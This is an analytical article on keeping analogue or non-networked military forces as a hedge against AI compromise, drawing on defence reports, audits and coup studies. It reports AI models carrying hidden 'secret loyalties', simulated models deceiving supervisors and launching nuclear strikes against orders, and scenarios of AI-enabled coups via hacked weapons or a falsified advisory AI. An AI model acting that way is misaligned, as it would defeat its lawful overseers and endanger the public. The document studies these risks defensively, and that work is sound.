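# Analogue and non-networked military forces as a hedge against AI compromise

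## What an analogue force is, and what AI compromise would mean

An analogue or non-networked military force is part of a country's armed forces that fights with human skill, mechanical equipment and stand-alone devices instead of software, data links and artificial intelligence. Some writers want states to keep such a force as a hedge, so that a hacked, corrupted or disobedient AI could not disable or take over the whole military at once.

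Hardly anyone has proposed a complete army on those lines. The closest proposal is in Mark Hagerott's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an essay from late 2023. Hagerott, a former combat systems officer in the US Navy, wants the Pentagon to retire mature stand-alone equipment more slowly and to preserve some "non-networked, human-directed warfighting capabilities", but he says the military neither can nor should give up digital machines altogether. The countries that field low-technology forces today mostly do so because they have nothing better. *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, a 2016 study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives Cuba and Zimbabwe as examples of "digitally-independent" states. It says they are in this position more because they lack the money or the need for digital systems than as a conscious defence against hacking.

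### Analogue, non-networked, free of AI

Discussions often treat three different properties as one. Equipment is *analogue* if it works by mechanical, hydraulic or continuous electrical action and runs no software. It is *non-networked* if it exchanges no data with other machines in normal use. It is *free of AI* if its operation involves no machine-learned model.

Any of these can occur without the others. A 1940s field telephone exchange is analogue, but it is also a network that an enemy can tap or cut. A drone that flies under radio silence and finds its target by image recognition is non-networked for the whole flight, yet an AI model selects what it hits. A system without AI can also still be automated. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries, which ran on conventional software, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries worked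 in a largely automatic mode, and *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that this had conditioned their operators to trust whatever the system reported.

Freedom from AI is probably the hardest of these properties to establish, because AI can influence how a weapon is used even when the weapon contains none. A howitzer with optical sights is among the most analogue artillery, but an AI system can still determine where its shells land by drawing up the target list at the headquarters that sends the crew coordinates.

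### A ladder of technologies

Military equipment ranges from devices that contain no code to systems in which an AI model makes the choices.

| Rung | Military example | Proposals that aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle and mechanical devices | A navigator with a sextant and paper charts | Full analogue force; manual fallbacks |
| Analogue electronics | The original fire-control radar of the SA-3, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile | Full analogue force; emergency bypass controls |
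| Fixed-function digital devices | An electronic artillery fuze whose logic the factory sets for good | Simpler weapons |
| Programmable computers behind an air gap | A mission-planning computer in a room with no outside line | Small protected force |
| Networked systems | The SA-3 after its digital upgrade, taking targets from a distant headquarters | Secure and varied digital forces |
| AI-directed systems | A drone that selects its own target | Secure and varied digital forces; current US policy |

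An *air gap* is the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. An air-gapped computer is still programmable, so somebody has to carry new software to it from time to time. A fixed-function device is also digital, but it accepts no new instructions after it leaves the factory. Age is a poor guide to a piece of equipment's place on the ladder, since a forty-year-old computer that takes updates ranks higher than a new fuze that does not.

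The SA-3 shows how digitising an analogue system can improve its performance while making it more vulnerable to compromise. In the CNAS account, the analogue radar needs a well-trained crew to read its difficult scope, and headquarters can pass them only a few targets. The digital version is easy to read, follows more targets and counters jamming automatically. Its makers advertise a probability of 0.72 to 0.99 that a missile destroys its target, against 0.5 for the analogue original, though both are sales figures. The upgrade also gives an attacker a network, software and bought-in computer parts to target. And because the crew no longer need to understand the radar to operate it, they may fail to notice when somebody is feeding it false targets.

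The proposals in the right-hand column differ in how much of the force they would move down the ladder. A *hedge force* is a whole unit that a state maintains mainly because it should still work if the main force is compromised. The small protected force is a similar idea. Its advocates look for the *thin line*, the smallest set of forces and communications that must keep working under the worst attack, and they accept computers in it if those computers are well enough guarded. A *manual fallback* is a smaller measure still, a human skill or simple device that a modern unit can use when its digital systems fail. Much of what Hagerott asks for is manual fallbacks. He wants sailors to learn celestial navigation, and he recalls with approval the "Get-Home Box" on his own ship, a bypass that let the crew steer with basic electro-mechanical signals after the advanced electronics had failed.

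CNAS prefers a middle option, a "digitally-enabled" force that uses data links but does not need them. For example, a radar site could accept targeting data from elsewhere and still aim by itself when the data stop. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, has published a similar recommendation that the Pentagon use technology where appropriate without fully integrating it into every weapon. Those who would rather secure and diversify digital forces would keep the equipment highly digital and try to make it harder to subvert.

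### Three ways AI could compromise a military

*AI compromise* here means any case in which AI causes military systems to fail or to serve someone other than their lawful commanders, and these cases can be quite different from one another.

An outside attacker may use AI to break into a system even if the system contains no AI. A hostile state could, for example, have a model search a supply network's code for undiscovered flaws and write programs that exploit them. According to a briefing sheet from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), advanced models can already do this, and can run complex cyber operations with minimal human input. The sheet accompanied a White House executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed several departments to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at such work.

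A model may also be compromised before the military starts using it. A developer, a rogue employee or an intruder in the training process could give it a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Such a model would do its ordinary work well and pass tests until a situation arose where its loyalty mattered. Several scenarios for AI-assisted coups depend on this possibility. Hagerott worried about an older form of it when he wrote that an opponent might gain a strategic advantage through "the changing loyalties of a single programmer".

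An AI system may also pursue aims that nobody meant to give it. The evidence in military settings comes mostly from simulations. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise two sets of experiments. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five language models played the leaders of rival nations, and all five escalated the crises they were in. Most of the models made violent or nuclear moves, though rarely. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models, some of which deceived their supervisors without being told to and even launched nuclear strikes against orders. These crises were role-played, and the models are now well out of date. The results show that a model can disobey orders in a simulated war, but not that it has a settled aim or would act on one with real weapons.

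These three threats need different remedies. Cutting a weapon's network connection helps a good deal against an outside attacker, but very little against a secret loyalty in a model on board a drone, since the model travels with the drone. Taking AI out of the weapon deals with that threat, but if the weapon still runs on networked software, a wayward model elsewhere could break into it just as a human hacker would. Only an analogue weapon could offer some protection against all three, and even then the people who give its crew orders may still rely on computers that could be compromised.

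### Common-mode failure

A military can survive the loss of many individual systems. The hedge is meant to guard against *common-mode failure*, in which one cause disables many systems together because they share a component, a supplier or a network. CNAS mentions a civilian example from 8 July 2015, when a fault in a shared router grounded 1,200 United Airlines flights, although the aircraft themselves could all fly.

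Sharing software can greatly raise the chance that every system fails at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has ten air-defence batteries, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of failing on a given night. The chance that all ten fail together is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten take updates from one software supplier, and there is a 1 per cent chance that an update disables every battery at once, the chance of having no air defence rises to about one in a hundred. Buying an eleventh battery of the same type would not reduce that risk, but adding an old gun battery that fails three nights in ten and does not use the software would cut it to about three in a thousand.

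A hedge can therefore be worth having even if it is worse than the main force and fails more often, provided it fails for different reasons. That can easily stop being true. If the old guns wait for permission from a headquarters that runs the same supplier's software as the main force, the figure goes back to one in a hundred.

Hagerott makes the same point about people. When Afghan soldiers turned their weapons on American troops during the war in Afghanistan, each attack stayed local, whereas a corrupted fleet of drones could attack its owner everywhere at once. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since armies have mutinied and one forged order can mislead many honest officers. But persuading soldiers one at a time is still slower than sending a software update to a fleet.

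### Why the question is live in 2026

The United States is quickly putting shared AI models into its military. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a strategy for building an "AI-first" fighting force. It directs officials to ensure that the newest commercial models can go into use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model does what people intend. The strategy also says that exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems will face a funding review, and a hedge force that trained to fight without either would be an obvious candidate.

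In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Kane and Chaudhry say it sets a one-month deadline, but the public text sets none, and the 30-day rule comes from the January strategy. The memorandum also addresses AI compromise by requiring agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which troops depend. This requirement covers outside attackers and suppliers who interfere with a system. The memorandum relies on testing to detect a loyalty or aim already in the model at delivery.

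The government has been cutting back on testing. In 2025, Hegseth removed nearly 100 civilian posts from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent judge of whether new weapons work, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes remaining staff who took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. By February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track purchasing route, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). The office has since removed all its public reports from its website, and *Pentagon scraps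 public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) quotes two members of Congress who protested.

Those figures cover weapons of every kind and don't separate out AI. The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale required. A supporter of analogue forces could take this as a reason to keep some units without AI, but Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent testing centres so that commanders can adopt more AI and trust it.

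It is harder to say how far American forces already depend on AI. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house service for using commercial models, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), though a clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot can presumably draft them without one. Targeting is a more serious case. In this year's Operation Epic Fury, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a platform called Maven, to generate and rank targets far faster than in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Elsewhere, adoption has been slower than the policy called for. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, and that a single security authorisation can take twelve to eighteen months. Eight AI companies, up from one before May, may now serve the Pentagon's most highly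 classified networks, which makes a failure common to all of them less likely.

The next big step is an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December, its planners had an internal memo with near-term deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

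## The case for keeping forces that work without networks or AI

Hagerott makes the fullest military case for automating more slowly in *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*. The essay is undated, but he probably finished it in the last weeks of 2023, since it mentions the 7 October attack on Israel and places a Pentagon announcement of that year simply "in September". The idea came to him about ten years earlier, at four war games on the future of technology sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The players often argued that the faster and more automated side would win, and Hagerott says this persuaded him at the time. He later became troubled that the designers of such games assumed this when they should have tested it.

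### Speed, trust and a balance nobody can see

Hagerott traces the assumption to John Boyd, an Air Force colonel and fighter pilot. Boyd taught that a fighter wins by observing, orienting, deciding and acting faster than the enemy, and computers can speed up each step. But Boyd had in mind a pilot in a cockpit with no network, and he could take the pilot's loyalty for granted. Hagerott estimates that in a century of air combat very few American fighter pilots, possibly none, have turned traitor in the air. When software makes the decision, an outsider may be able to make it work against its operators, and its speed then helps the outsider.

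How likely that is depends on who is ahead in cyber conflict, and Hagerott thinks governments can't know. A 50,000-ton battleship took years to build and couldn't be hidden, so a navy could see a rival's fleet growing. But a decisive lead in hacking might come from a single algorithm written by a small team in an ordinary office building. The United States has been adding digital devices to its forces on the unstated assumption that it will stay ahead.

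AI has made this worry more pressing. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026), a DefenseScoop report from September, quotes Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, a cyber defence commander, who called the ways an adversary could use cyber agents "mind-boggling in terms of the complexity". The uncertainty doesn't prove that America is falling behind, because if nobody can measure the balance, it could equally be moving in America's favour. Hagerott needs only the weaker claim that a country shouldn't stake its whole military on a lead it can't measure.

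Hagerott next argues that each new device adds to the *attack surface*, the points where an attacker can try to get into a system. The Pentagon already has millions of devices, and its own staff may not know what is inside them. Hagerott quotes an official at the Air Force Research Laboratory who admitted that programme offices and contractors do not have a clear view of what is in the electronics they send to the field.

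A computer break-in also does more damage in the field than in an office. Office technicians can usually patch the flaw and restore the data from a backup, but a ship that loses its navigation near rocks or its defences under missile attack may sink before anyone can write a patch. Unlike one soldier's treachery, the damage can also spread, since a hacker who has corrupted one drone in a fleet can probably corrupt the rest.

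People can also notice failures that instruments don't show. Hagerott's example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site while the control screens showed nothing wrong. He argues that technicians who had listened to the machines would have heard the damage and could have stopped it, though this is a guess about what better-trained people would have done. He also gives a real case in which a simple device let a person overrule an automated weapon. When he was a combat systems officer, his ship's Aegis air-defence computer began to act on its own, and he turned an analogue key that cut the firing signal.

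### What tests of American weapons have found

The best public evidence for the argument about attack surfaces is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). The auditors read the Pentagon's own security tests of major weapons under development between 2012 and 2017, and nearly every programme tested had flaws serious enough to threaten the weapon's mission. One test team displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. In another test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day.

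The testers mostly used simple tools, and the operators often didn't notice them. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another kept rebooting a weapon system, and the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed. One programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment.

These results may overstate the danger, because the weapons were still in development and their makers may have fixed some flaws before delivery. They may also understate it, since one test team had just 41 hours with its system, while a hostile state could spend years. More important for the hedge, the examples show that individual systems were easy to break into, but not that an attacker could disable many different types on the same day. GAO does warn that an attacker who gets into one system may reach others through the networks that connect them.

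GAO's findings also complicate the advice to keep old equipment. Pentagon officials paid little attention to the cybersecurity of weapons until about 2014, so the department probably owns a generation of digital weapons whose designers hardly considered it. Connecting those weapons to newer, safer ones puts the newer ones at risk. Hagerott wants to keep mature equipment that stands alone, which excludes a networked computer from the 1990s. Bernstein (2026) reports in *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* that the Pentagon is still trying to secure its older hardware.

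Progress since 2018 has been patchy. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) reports that the Pentagon had more testing and better access to experts, but three of the five programmes it examined had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. The Army issued guidance on the problem in 2022. The Navy expects to finish its own by the end of fiscal year 2028, ten years after the first audit. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to Hegseth, lists the missing guidance among the matters that need his personal attention.

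GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that fewer major programmes had carried out key cybersecurity assessments on time than a year earlier. Among fast-track programmes, only 4 of 19 had done the recommended assessments or planned to do them before moving to the next stage. Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", which means verifying every user and device that tries to connect to a system. Some said they had no strategy because their systems weren't connected to a network, although GAO had pointed out in 2018 that an attacker might also get in through a radio or radar receiver.

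GAO consistently recommends better security. Its evidence supports Hagerott's diagnosis, but a reader could just as well conclude that the Pentagon should improve its contracts and password practices.

### What Hagerott would keep

Besides retiring stand-alone equipment more slowly, Hagerott would slow down new programmes that replace human skill and decision-making. He would train crews to move, fight and communicate using only messages that a person can read or hear. He would also put people who know enough to make basic repairs back in the control rooms of ships and bases. He cites the navies that kept sails on their early steamships as a precedent for holding on to an older method.

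Some of what he wants is digital. In the 1950s, he recalls, the US Navy planned to put a large mainframe on one ship and have it broadcast to the whole squadron. The Navy decided this was too vulnerable and gave every ship a computer that could work alone. He thinks the same reasoning favours many small military clouds over one big one. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) concerns a breach of an Air Force system that brings together applications for command and control, logistics and personnel data. Cloud One is a single system even though four cloud providers power it, so buying from several suppliers doesn't by itself produce separate systems.

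In his most radical suggestion, Hagerott asks whether the United States should limit the range of its nuclear missiles so that only a bomber crew or a submarine captain who had travelled close enough could launch an attack. An enemy who hacked a long-range missile might redirect it towards an ally, so he would rather have people guide the weapon for most of the way. Taken literally, this would abolish land-based intercontinental missiles, one of the three parts of the American nuclear deterrent. Hagerott raises the idea as a possibility and doesn't work out the consequences. At a minimum, he wants the Pentagon to keep nuclear command and control out of larger networks, especially any that AI helps to run. He also proposes arms-control talks with China and Russia on digital devices in nuclear weapons.

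Hagerott wants some units to be able to fight without networks, not a wholly analogue military, but he gives no figure for how many. Where speed is critical, as in missile defence, he would accept automation and its risks. He admits that keeping more people and older systems might cost more. He also relies on the claims that no program can fully check another and that humans are "all but impervious to cyberattack", both of which need separate examination.

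### Fighting after the electronics fail

Casey Christie, who runs a private security firm in London, is concerned with a different danger, that jamming, cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can burn out electronics over a wide area, will disable an army's technology. In Small Wars Journal's *Future War Will Be Fought with Sticks and Stones* (2025), he predicts that the army that can still fight when its technology has stopped working will win the next great war. He reasons that if every major power has such weapons, each will use them in the first days of a war, leaving both sides with rifles, artillery and paper maps.

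Christie therefore wants armies to invest as heavily in "analogue resilience" as in digital capability. By this he means shielded communications, weapons that crews can aim by hand, supply systems that need no computers, and junior leaders who can act without instructions. He calls these things insurance, but spending as much on them as on the digital force would make the insurance very expensive, particularly as he concedes that the collapse he describes may never happen. He offers little evidence that it will, apart from front-line practice in Ukraine and some recent changes in Western training.

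His scenario is also easier for a low-technology force than AI compromise would be. If pulse weapons and jamming disable both armies' electronics, soldiers who have practised with maps and field telephones will meet an enemy no better equipped than they are. If an enemy has corrupted only their own army's AI, the same soldiers will face an opponent whose drones and networks still work. Whoever corrupted the AI might even send the army's own drones against them. An analogue unit's fighting value therefore depends heavily on why the main force has failed, and evidence that such units do well when both sides are jammed doesn't show how they would do when only one side's AI is compromised.

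### Soldiers who can refuse

The political case for keeping humans in the force rests on a government's need for its soldiers' cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this need restrains rulers. A government can't badly mistreat its soldiers and police, or the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations. Even a totalitarian state has to find people to staff its security services. If machines replace those people, both restraints weaken, and the state can use AI to watch for unrest and stop it early.

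Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. Today, coup plotters have to persuade human soldiers to take part. Coups are rare in mature democracies, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If an army were sufficiently automated, plotters would not face this obstacle.

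One report includes hacking among its routes to a coup. In this scenario, a small group has sole access to AI systems far better at breaking into computers than anyone else's, and the military has been replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons. A single AI project has designed most of these weapons in a hurry and reused much of the same software, so a few flaws let the group break into most of them. The group disables some of the weapons and takes control of others. In the report's example, a president in dispute with the legislature does this with the help of a few senior officials, imposes martial law and disbands the legislature. The plotters don't need the whole military, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop the rest from intervening.

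Forethought wrote in April 2025 that military AI was not yet autonomous or widespread enough for a coup that relied on it. Soldiers' refusal to take part is also a less dependable protection than the argument may suggest. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, when every army consisted of people. Refusal seems to work best in countries where soldiers already expect it of one another, and those countries have the most to lose from replacing soldiers with AI.

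Neither paper proposes an analogue force. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, check it for secret loyalties, use powerful AI to strengthen its defences, and make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They value a person's ability to refuse, which a soldier with a modern digital weapon also has.

A battalion that rejects an unlawful order can do little to resist if the plotters can shut down its vehicles and radios remotely. It may also be misled. In another of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI system that advises the military and use it to tell everyone that a coup has wide support and has already succeeded. Soldiers who could reach other units by field telephone or courier could find out that this was false. The political argument therefore supports human units whose weapons nobody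 can switch off remotely and whose commanders have another way to get news, which is narrower than a case for old technology in general. Keeping such units also carries a risk, since a few battalions that nobody can switch off are enough to carry out a conventional coup.

### The arithmetic of a hedge

None of these writers calculates whether a hedge would be worth its price. A simple model can at least show what one has to believe. Suppose a country spends a share *s* of its military budget on a hedge force, and that each dollar there buys *c* times as much fighting power as a dollar spent on the main force. Over some period, say a decade, the main force has a probability *p* of being wholly compromised, and the hedge has a probability *q*. If 1 stands for the power that the whole budget would buy in an uncompromised main force, the expected power is:

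(1 − s)(1 − p) + s · c · (1 − q)

If, for illustration, *s* = 0.05, *c* = 0.3, *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.01, the country's expected power without the hedge is 0.95. With the hedge it is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.917, which is roughly 3.4 per cent lower. If the two failures are independent, the hedge reduces the chance of having no working force from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent (0.05 × 0.01).

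The hedge is a poor choice if only expected power matters, because with these values of *c* and *q* it would raise expected power only if the main force had more than a 70 per cent chance of being compromised. A supporter therefore has to believe that losing all military power is much worse than losing nearly all of it.

The model can quantify "much worse". After a compromise, the surviving hedge has 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 of full strength, or 1.5 per cent. Let a full force be worth 1 to the country and no force be worth 0. The hedge reduces this value by about 0.035 when the main force works, and adds the value of the 1.5 per cent remnant when it doesn't. The table gives the value the remnant must have for the loss and gain to balance, with the other figures unchanged.

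| Chance that the main force is compromised | Worth the remnant needs for the hedge to break even |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 (impossible, as the full force is worth 1) |
| 5% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.14 |

At a 5 per cent risk, 1.5 per cent of the strength has to do two-thirds of the job. That is demanding, but conceivable for some jobs. A single surviving submarine with nuclear missiles might deter an attack almost as well as a whole fleet, and one loyal battalion in the capital might be enough to stop a coup. But 1.5 per cent of an army would do very little against an invasion. On these figures, the hedge makes more sense for nuclear forces and for protecting the government than as a small copy of the whole military.

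The threshold in the table depends on the assumption that the last 5 per cent of spending on the main force is worth as much as any other 5 per cent. If a large military gets only half as much from it, the hedge reduces the military's worth by about 0.01 instead of 0.035 when the main force works, and the worth needed at a 5 per cent risk falls to about a fifth. Nobody knows the true value of *p*, the chance of losing the whole main force together. GAO's tests don't supply it, because a weak password on one weapon is a much smaller event.

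The hedge's independence from the main force matters just as much. If the main force has a 5 per cent risk of compromise, and whatever compromises it also disables the hedge half the time, the chance of having no force is 2.5 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent. At that level of risk, the hedge isn't worth its cost once it fails in more than about a third of the cases where the main force does, even if the remnant were worth as much as the full force. A hedge unit that ordered its fuel and ammunition through the same logistics software as the main force could easily exceed that rate.

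The formula also treats a compromised force as merely absent. If an attacker takes control of it, the country is worse off than if it had no main force, so it gains more from having a hedge. But the hedge, with its 1.5 per cent, would then have to fight the weapons bought with the other 95 per cent of the budget.

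## Intermediate proposals: a small protected force, simpler systems and manual fallbacks

Old equipment is an expensive hedge because each dollar spent on it buys little fighting power. Several advisers to the US government have proposed hedges that keep modern weapons. Some of these proposals would thoroughly protect a few bombers and submarines. Others would simplify the computers in the most important systems, or give ordinary crews a crude way to keep operating when their electronics fail.

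The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) contains the most detailed plan for a small protected force. The Board is a committee that independently advises the Secretary of Defense. After an 18-month study, its 24-member task force concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent, and that protecting every system against one was "neither feasible nor affordable".

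### Six tiers of attacker

The Board sorted attackers into six tiers by their skill and resources, and it recommended a different response as the tiers rise.

| Tier | What the attacker can do | The Board's response |
|---|---|---|
| I | Use malicious code that others wrote, against known flaws | Ordinary defences, properly run |
| II | Write their own tools to exploit publicly known flaws | Ordinary defences, properly run |
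| III | Discover new flaws and exploit them | Defences, plus preparations to limit the damage |
| IV | Do the same with large, well-organised criminal or state teams | Defences, plus preparations to limit the damage |
| V | Create flaws by tampering with products during design, manufacture or delivery | Deterrence, backed by forces that would survive the attack |
| VI | Combine tampering with spies, bribery and break-ins, in many operations at once | Deterrence, backed by forces that would survive the attack |

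Attackers in Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and several years on an operation. In 2013 the Defense Science Board put only a few countries in these tiers, such as the United States, China and Russia. Its main historical example was a set of typewriters that Soviet agents had bugged. These attackers usually try simple methods first, partly to hide among ordinary hackers, so a simple attack can still come from a sophisticated attacker.

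The tiers predate modern AI and partly measure how much money and staff an attacker needs. A model that finds undiscovered flaws cheaply could give a small group the abilities of Tier III or IV. It would help less with tampering, which still requires access to a factory or a delivery. But a developer who gives a model a secret loyalty is already in the position of a Tier V attacker, because the flaw is in the product before the customer receives it.

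Much of the Board's evidence came from red teams, groups of friendly experts who play the attacker in tests and exercises. They always got into military networks using Tier I and II methods, including tools that anyone could download. They typically caused so much disruption that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the cyberattack. In one case, the same person let a red team in through the same known weakness two years running.

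These results show that the military was bad at basic security, but they are weaker evidence for a separate force. The Board itself says that good ordinary defences can stop attackers in the lowest two tiers. The case for setting some units apart depends on attackers in Tiers V and VI, where the Board had to extrapolate, reasoning that if a few people could do so much damage in a few days, a rich and patient state could do far more.

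The Board also had a technical reason to think that defence alone would fail. Commercial operating systems had grown to nearly 50 million lines of code, and complex chips to more than 2 billion transistors. Fully testing one such system or chip would take years, and although testing can reveal weaknesses, it cannot prove that a system is secure.

### Twenty aircraft and a few submarines

The Defense Science Board proposed a "protected-conventional" force, a small set of non-nuclear weapons that would still work after a catastrophic cyberattack. Without it, a president whose ordinary forces had failed might have to choose between doing nothing and using nuclear weapons. The force would include long-range bombers and cruise-missile submarines. Four such submarines at sea could carry more than 600 missiles. The Board also wanted long-range conventional missiles, though the United States had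 none in service.

The force would need its own "out-of-band" communications, meaning links that don't run through the network they are meant to replace. The Board suggested dedicated fibre-optic cables, protected satellite links and the very low radio frequencies that reach submarines. These links would build on the thin line of communications that already served the nuclear forces.

Only part of each fleet would belong to the force. For example, the Board imagined reserving 20 aircraft, chosen by tail number from a fleet of hundreds, solely for this role. B-52 bombers at the time flew both nuclear and conventional missions. More people had access to them during conventional work, which gave a hostile insider more chances to tamper with them.

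These aircraft would still contain many computers. Ideally, their crews could return every system to a known, trusted state after an attack. Until engineers worked out how to do this, the Board wanted the military to control the components throughout their lives and keep them off general networks. On the ladder of technologies, the force would mostly be at the level of programmable computers behind an air gap.

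The Board also recommended "war reserve simplified operating systems", but didn't explain how they would work. A war-reserve mode is one that a force holds back in peacetime so that an enemy can't study it. A simpler operating system should also contain fewer flaws. But software that hardly anyone uses may contain undiscovered faults, and crews would need a way to practise with it in secret.

The Board judged that the protected units would be "slightly" less capable than ordinary ones without a cyber threat, because they couldn't use the military's networks. It expected them to be far more capable against an opponent who used cyberattacks. Nobody had measured either difference. The Board had searched industry, universities and government for a way to measure or predict a system's resilience, and found none. "Slightly" is plausible for a bomber attacking a fixed target whose position the crew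 know before take-off. The loss would probably be greater against moving ships, since the crew would need other units to tell them where the ships had gone.

The Defense Science Board proposed three measurements for later use: whether a weapon could stay in contact with national leaders, survive until launch and deliver its payload. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of all three is about 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so on average about 15 of 20 aircraft would succeed. But the average would be the same if all 20 succeeded in 73 per cent of attacks and none did in the rest. All 20 failing together is the common-mode failure that the force is supposed to prevent, so the Pentagon would need to know how often that happens as well as how often each aircraft fails.

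### What the protected force would cost, and what it might miss

The Defense Science Board estimated that protecting the nuclear deterrent and building the protected-conventional force would together cost more than $500 million a year for three to five years, or at least $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion in total. This figure is very rough because the Board made no detailed estimate, didn't separate the two tasks, and used the highest of four cost brackets, which has no upper limit.

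Completely isolating the chosen systems, rebuilding them with chips from trusted factories and adding other navigation and fire-control methods could quickly cost billions. The Board preferred cheaper compromises. It proposed putting some of the capability in submarines, which already operate in isolation, and reserving certain bombers for critical missions.

Those compromises leave the force exposed to chips altered before installation, because reserving a bomber only limits who can touch it from then on. The Board described a chip that would pass every test and then fail when the aircraft reached a certain speed or location, even without a network connection. The cheap version therefore protects well against remote attacks and casual access, but less well against the supply-chain tampering that defines Tier V.

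Such a force could still be a better use of money than an old-fashioned hedge. In the earlier example, at a 5 per cent risk of compromise, the surviving remnant had to be worth two-thirds of a full military to justify its cost. That assumed each dollar spent on the hedge bought 0.3 times as much fighting power as a dollar spent on the main force. If "slightly less capable" means 0.9 times as much, the same 5 per cent of the budget preserves 4.5 per cent of full strength instead of 1.5 per cent, and the remnant needs to be worth only about a tenth of a full military.

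A modern protected force shares designs and suppliers with the main force, so it is more likely than an old one to fail along with it. But even if it failed in half the cases where the main force did, it would need to be worth only about a fifth of a full military. Its advantage over the old-fashioned hedge would disappear only if that share rose to about 85 per cent, though a flaw in a chip that both forces used could easily raise it that high.

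Vincent Manzo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, raised two objections in *A Cyber-Survivable Military* (The National Interest, 2013). The first is that weapons held in reserve aren't available for the more frequent conflicts with opponents who have no advanced cyber weapons. The Board's estimate doesn't include the cost of that loss.

Manzo's second objection was that a disarming cyberattack might not be feasible. An attacker would have to get into many secure systems, study them and write code for each, and would need physical access to any that were air-gapped. The code would then have to stay hidden and keep working for months or years until a war began, while the Americans updated their software and looked for intruders. He still allowed that the plan might be a prudent hedge. It could also calm a crisis, because leaders who trust some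 of their weapons to survive are under less pressure to use them early.

AI weakens the second objection. A capable model could do much of the work of studying systems and rewriting code as those systems change. A secret loyalty in an AI model would avoid much of the difficulty, since the military itself would install the model on every system that used it. Updates might remove the loyalty, but only if the next version came from an uncompromised source.

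### The Thin Line

In 2017 the Defense Science Board was still asking the Pentagon to decide which units should belong to a small protected force. Its *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017) called this force the "Thin Line" and recommended that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff propose its members, with a timetable, within three months.

The new version was larger. It included attack submarines armed with cruise missiles as well as the bigger guided-missile submarines, units that conduct offensive cyber operations, and the supporting communications, logistics and civilian infrastructure, especially electric power. The wider list makes sense, since a bomber can't take off if its base can't pump fuel. But it also makes the force harder to keep small and affordable, because all these supporting systems need protection too.

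The 2017 study came closer to proposing analogue equipment. Its list of techniques included "retro tech (electro-mechanical)", several independent supply chains and war-reserve modes. The Defense Science Board was willing to accept fewer connections and slower operations, and it recommended that new nuclear systems "should not be networked by default".

It also suggested changing systems faster than an attacker could study them and prepare tools. This is hard to reconcile with the 2013 goal of a trusted state that does not change over time. Each change may defeat an old attack, but it also gives an attacker a chance to tamper with the update. The two ideas are compatible only if someone can check each new version before the protected force adopts it.

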